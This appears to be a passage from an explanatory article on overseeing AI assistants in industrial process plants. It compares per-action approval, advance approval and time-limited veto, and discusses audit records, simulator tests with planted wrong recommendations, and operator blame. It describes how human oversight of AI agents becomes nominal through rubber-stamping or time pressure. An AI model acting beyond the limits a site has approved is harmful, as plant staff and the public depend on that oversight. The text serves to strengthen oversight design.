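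| Company claim | Measurement that would show a safety effect |
|---|---|
| Warnings come minutes before alarms | Share of warnings that were right, and of upsets that the assistant missed |
| The system resolves abnormal situations | Trips and alarm floods per operating year, before and after |
| New operators can perform like veterans | How both groups handle upsets when the advice is wrong or missing |
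| One operator can cover more of the plant | Response times when two units fail together |

Honeywell's announcements contain none of these measurements. Efficiency and downtime affect safety indirectly. Fewer shutdowns mean fewer risky restarts, but a plant can also cut downtime by running closer to its limits.

Bainbridge's argument gives buyers reason to question the claims about staffing in particular. A new operator can look up what a veteran would do, but stored knowledge doesn't provide the experience needed to see when that advice doesn't fit. Giving each operator a wider area works well while faults occur one at a time. But if the site loses its cooling water, every unit needs attention at once, and the operator has less time for each.

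### Three ways to approve an action

When an AI system can do more than advise, the site has to decide how a person authorises its actions.

| Design | What the operator must do | If the operator doesn't respond | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Judge every proposal before the deadline | The AI does nothing | Actions that are hard to reverse, such as a shutdown |
| Approve a class in advance | Agree limits beforehand, then notice when conditions no longer suit them | The AI acts within the limits | Fast, well-understood actions, such as starting a spare pump |
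| Veto within a time limit | Notice each proposal and object before time runs out | The AI acts | Small, reversible changes in a slow process |

Having the operator approve every action takes a lot of time, though it looks like the safest option. An agent that makes a new decision every five minutes, as in one of OperAItor's schedules, needs 12 approvals an hour. If each takes two minutes, the operator spends 24 minutes of every hour on approvals during an upset, when there are also alarms to answer.

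An operator who uses a veto properly has to check as much as one who approves each action individually. But unchecked proposals go ahead under a veto, while individual approval blocks them. Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals, ten of them wrong, and the operator has time to check 70% and catches every error in those. Three wrong actions go ahead with a veto, whereas individual approval stops all ten but also loses the plant 57 good actions. Which is worse depends on the process, because a missed feed cut can be as dangerous as a wrong one. If the operator lets everything through without looking, all ten wrong actions go ahead under either design.

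Advance approval lets people make the judgement when they have time to think. Engineers and operators can spend a week deciding that the optimiser may cut the feed to 80% whenever the flow is low and two thermometers give matching readings. During the upset, the operator only has to watch for conditions that the agreement doesn't cover. This is a smaller job, but people are bad at this kind of monitoring, so a program should enforce the agreed limits.

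*Let Me Take Over* calls similar arrangements human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, and argues that a fixed form of human presence isn't enough to keep control. A site could combine the designs, with advance approval for the spare pump, a veto for small setpoint changes and individual approval for a shutdown.

Abbas and colleagues propose a model that would use the plant's data and the operator's actions to predict whether that person can cope, and then suggest either manual control or automation. This could help someone facing 30 alarms. But it would also hand control to the software when the operator is least able to check it, so the software should then take only actions the site has already approved.

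### What explanations and records add

An explanation helps during an upset only if it lets the operator judge the AI's proposal more quickly. "Cooling valve 100% open, water flow 30%, spare pump available" gives the operator three facts to compare with the instruments. A fluent paragraph about the probable cause takes longer to read and may persuade the operator without providing anything to check. Shah (2026) similarly argues in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* that reviewers need both the evidence behind an AI's flags and a manageable workload.

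An adviser can also show when its answer is doubtful. In the European project's design, one model works out an exact setting and another gives a range. If the setting falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range and the procedure. This warns the operator that the models disagree, but it won't reveal a faulty sensor that gives both models wrong readings.

An audit record can show whether the oversight is real, though it can't help the operator in the moment. If operators approved 400 proposals out of 400, each within three seconds, the record shows that nobody was judging them. It should include what the operator saw and how much time remained, since an approval means little without that information.

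A site can also test oversight directly by putting wrong recommendations into simulator training. If operators catch the error in 29 tests out of 29, the site can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The tests should use the real time limits and normal alarm load, and operators shouldn't know which recommendations are wrong.

### Whether the operator is to blame

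Suppose the reactor is at 364 K, and the assistant diagnoses a failing main pump and recommends starting the spare. The temperature will reach the operating limit in four minutes, but sending someone to inspect the pump takes six, so the operator approves without an inspection. The real cause is a blocked strainer, so the spare doesn't help and the reactor trips. The employer carries most of the legal liability, but colleagues and managers may still blame the operator for approving the recommendation.

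People usually think blame is fair only if the person could have known better and acted differently. This operator couldn't have confirmed the cause in time. Refusing the advice wasn't safe either, because the reactor was heating up and doing nothing would also have led to a trip. The operator is responsible for the checks that were possible, such as a ten-second look at a separate flow reading, but not for a flaw that nobody could have found in four minutes.

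Operators accept authority along with the job, so they bear some responsibility for how they use it. An operator who knows that the approvals are a formality has a duty to report it, as an engineer has a duty not to sign an unchecked design. An operator who reported the problem and was told to carry on has done what the role allows. A critic could argue that nobody will take care unless someone answers for each action, but blaming people for failing at an impossible task doesn't make them more careful. It gives them a reason to hide their doubts or to reject all advice, including good advice.

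In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a wider pattern in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for behaviour they had little power to control. An approval button can have this effect even if nobody intends it. The people who chose the deadline, the number of proposals and the evidence on the screen bear more of the responsibility than the operator who had four minutes, because they had weeks to consider whether anyone could use the button properly.

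The simulator tests are a fair way to judge individual cases. If most trained operators catch a particular error with the same screen and the same amount of time, the site can reasonably ask why one of them missed it. But if most of them miss it, the approval step doesn't protect against that error, and the site should take the step out of its risk calculation.
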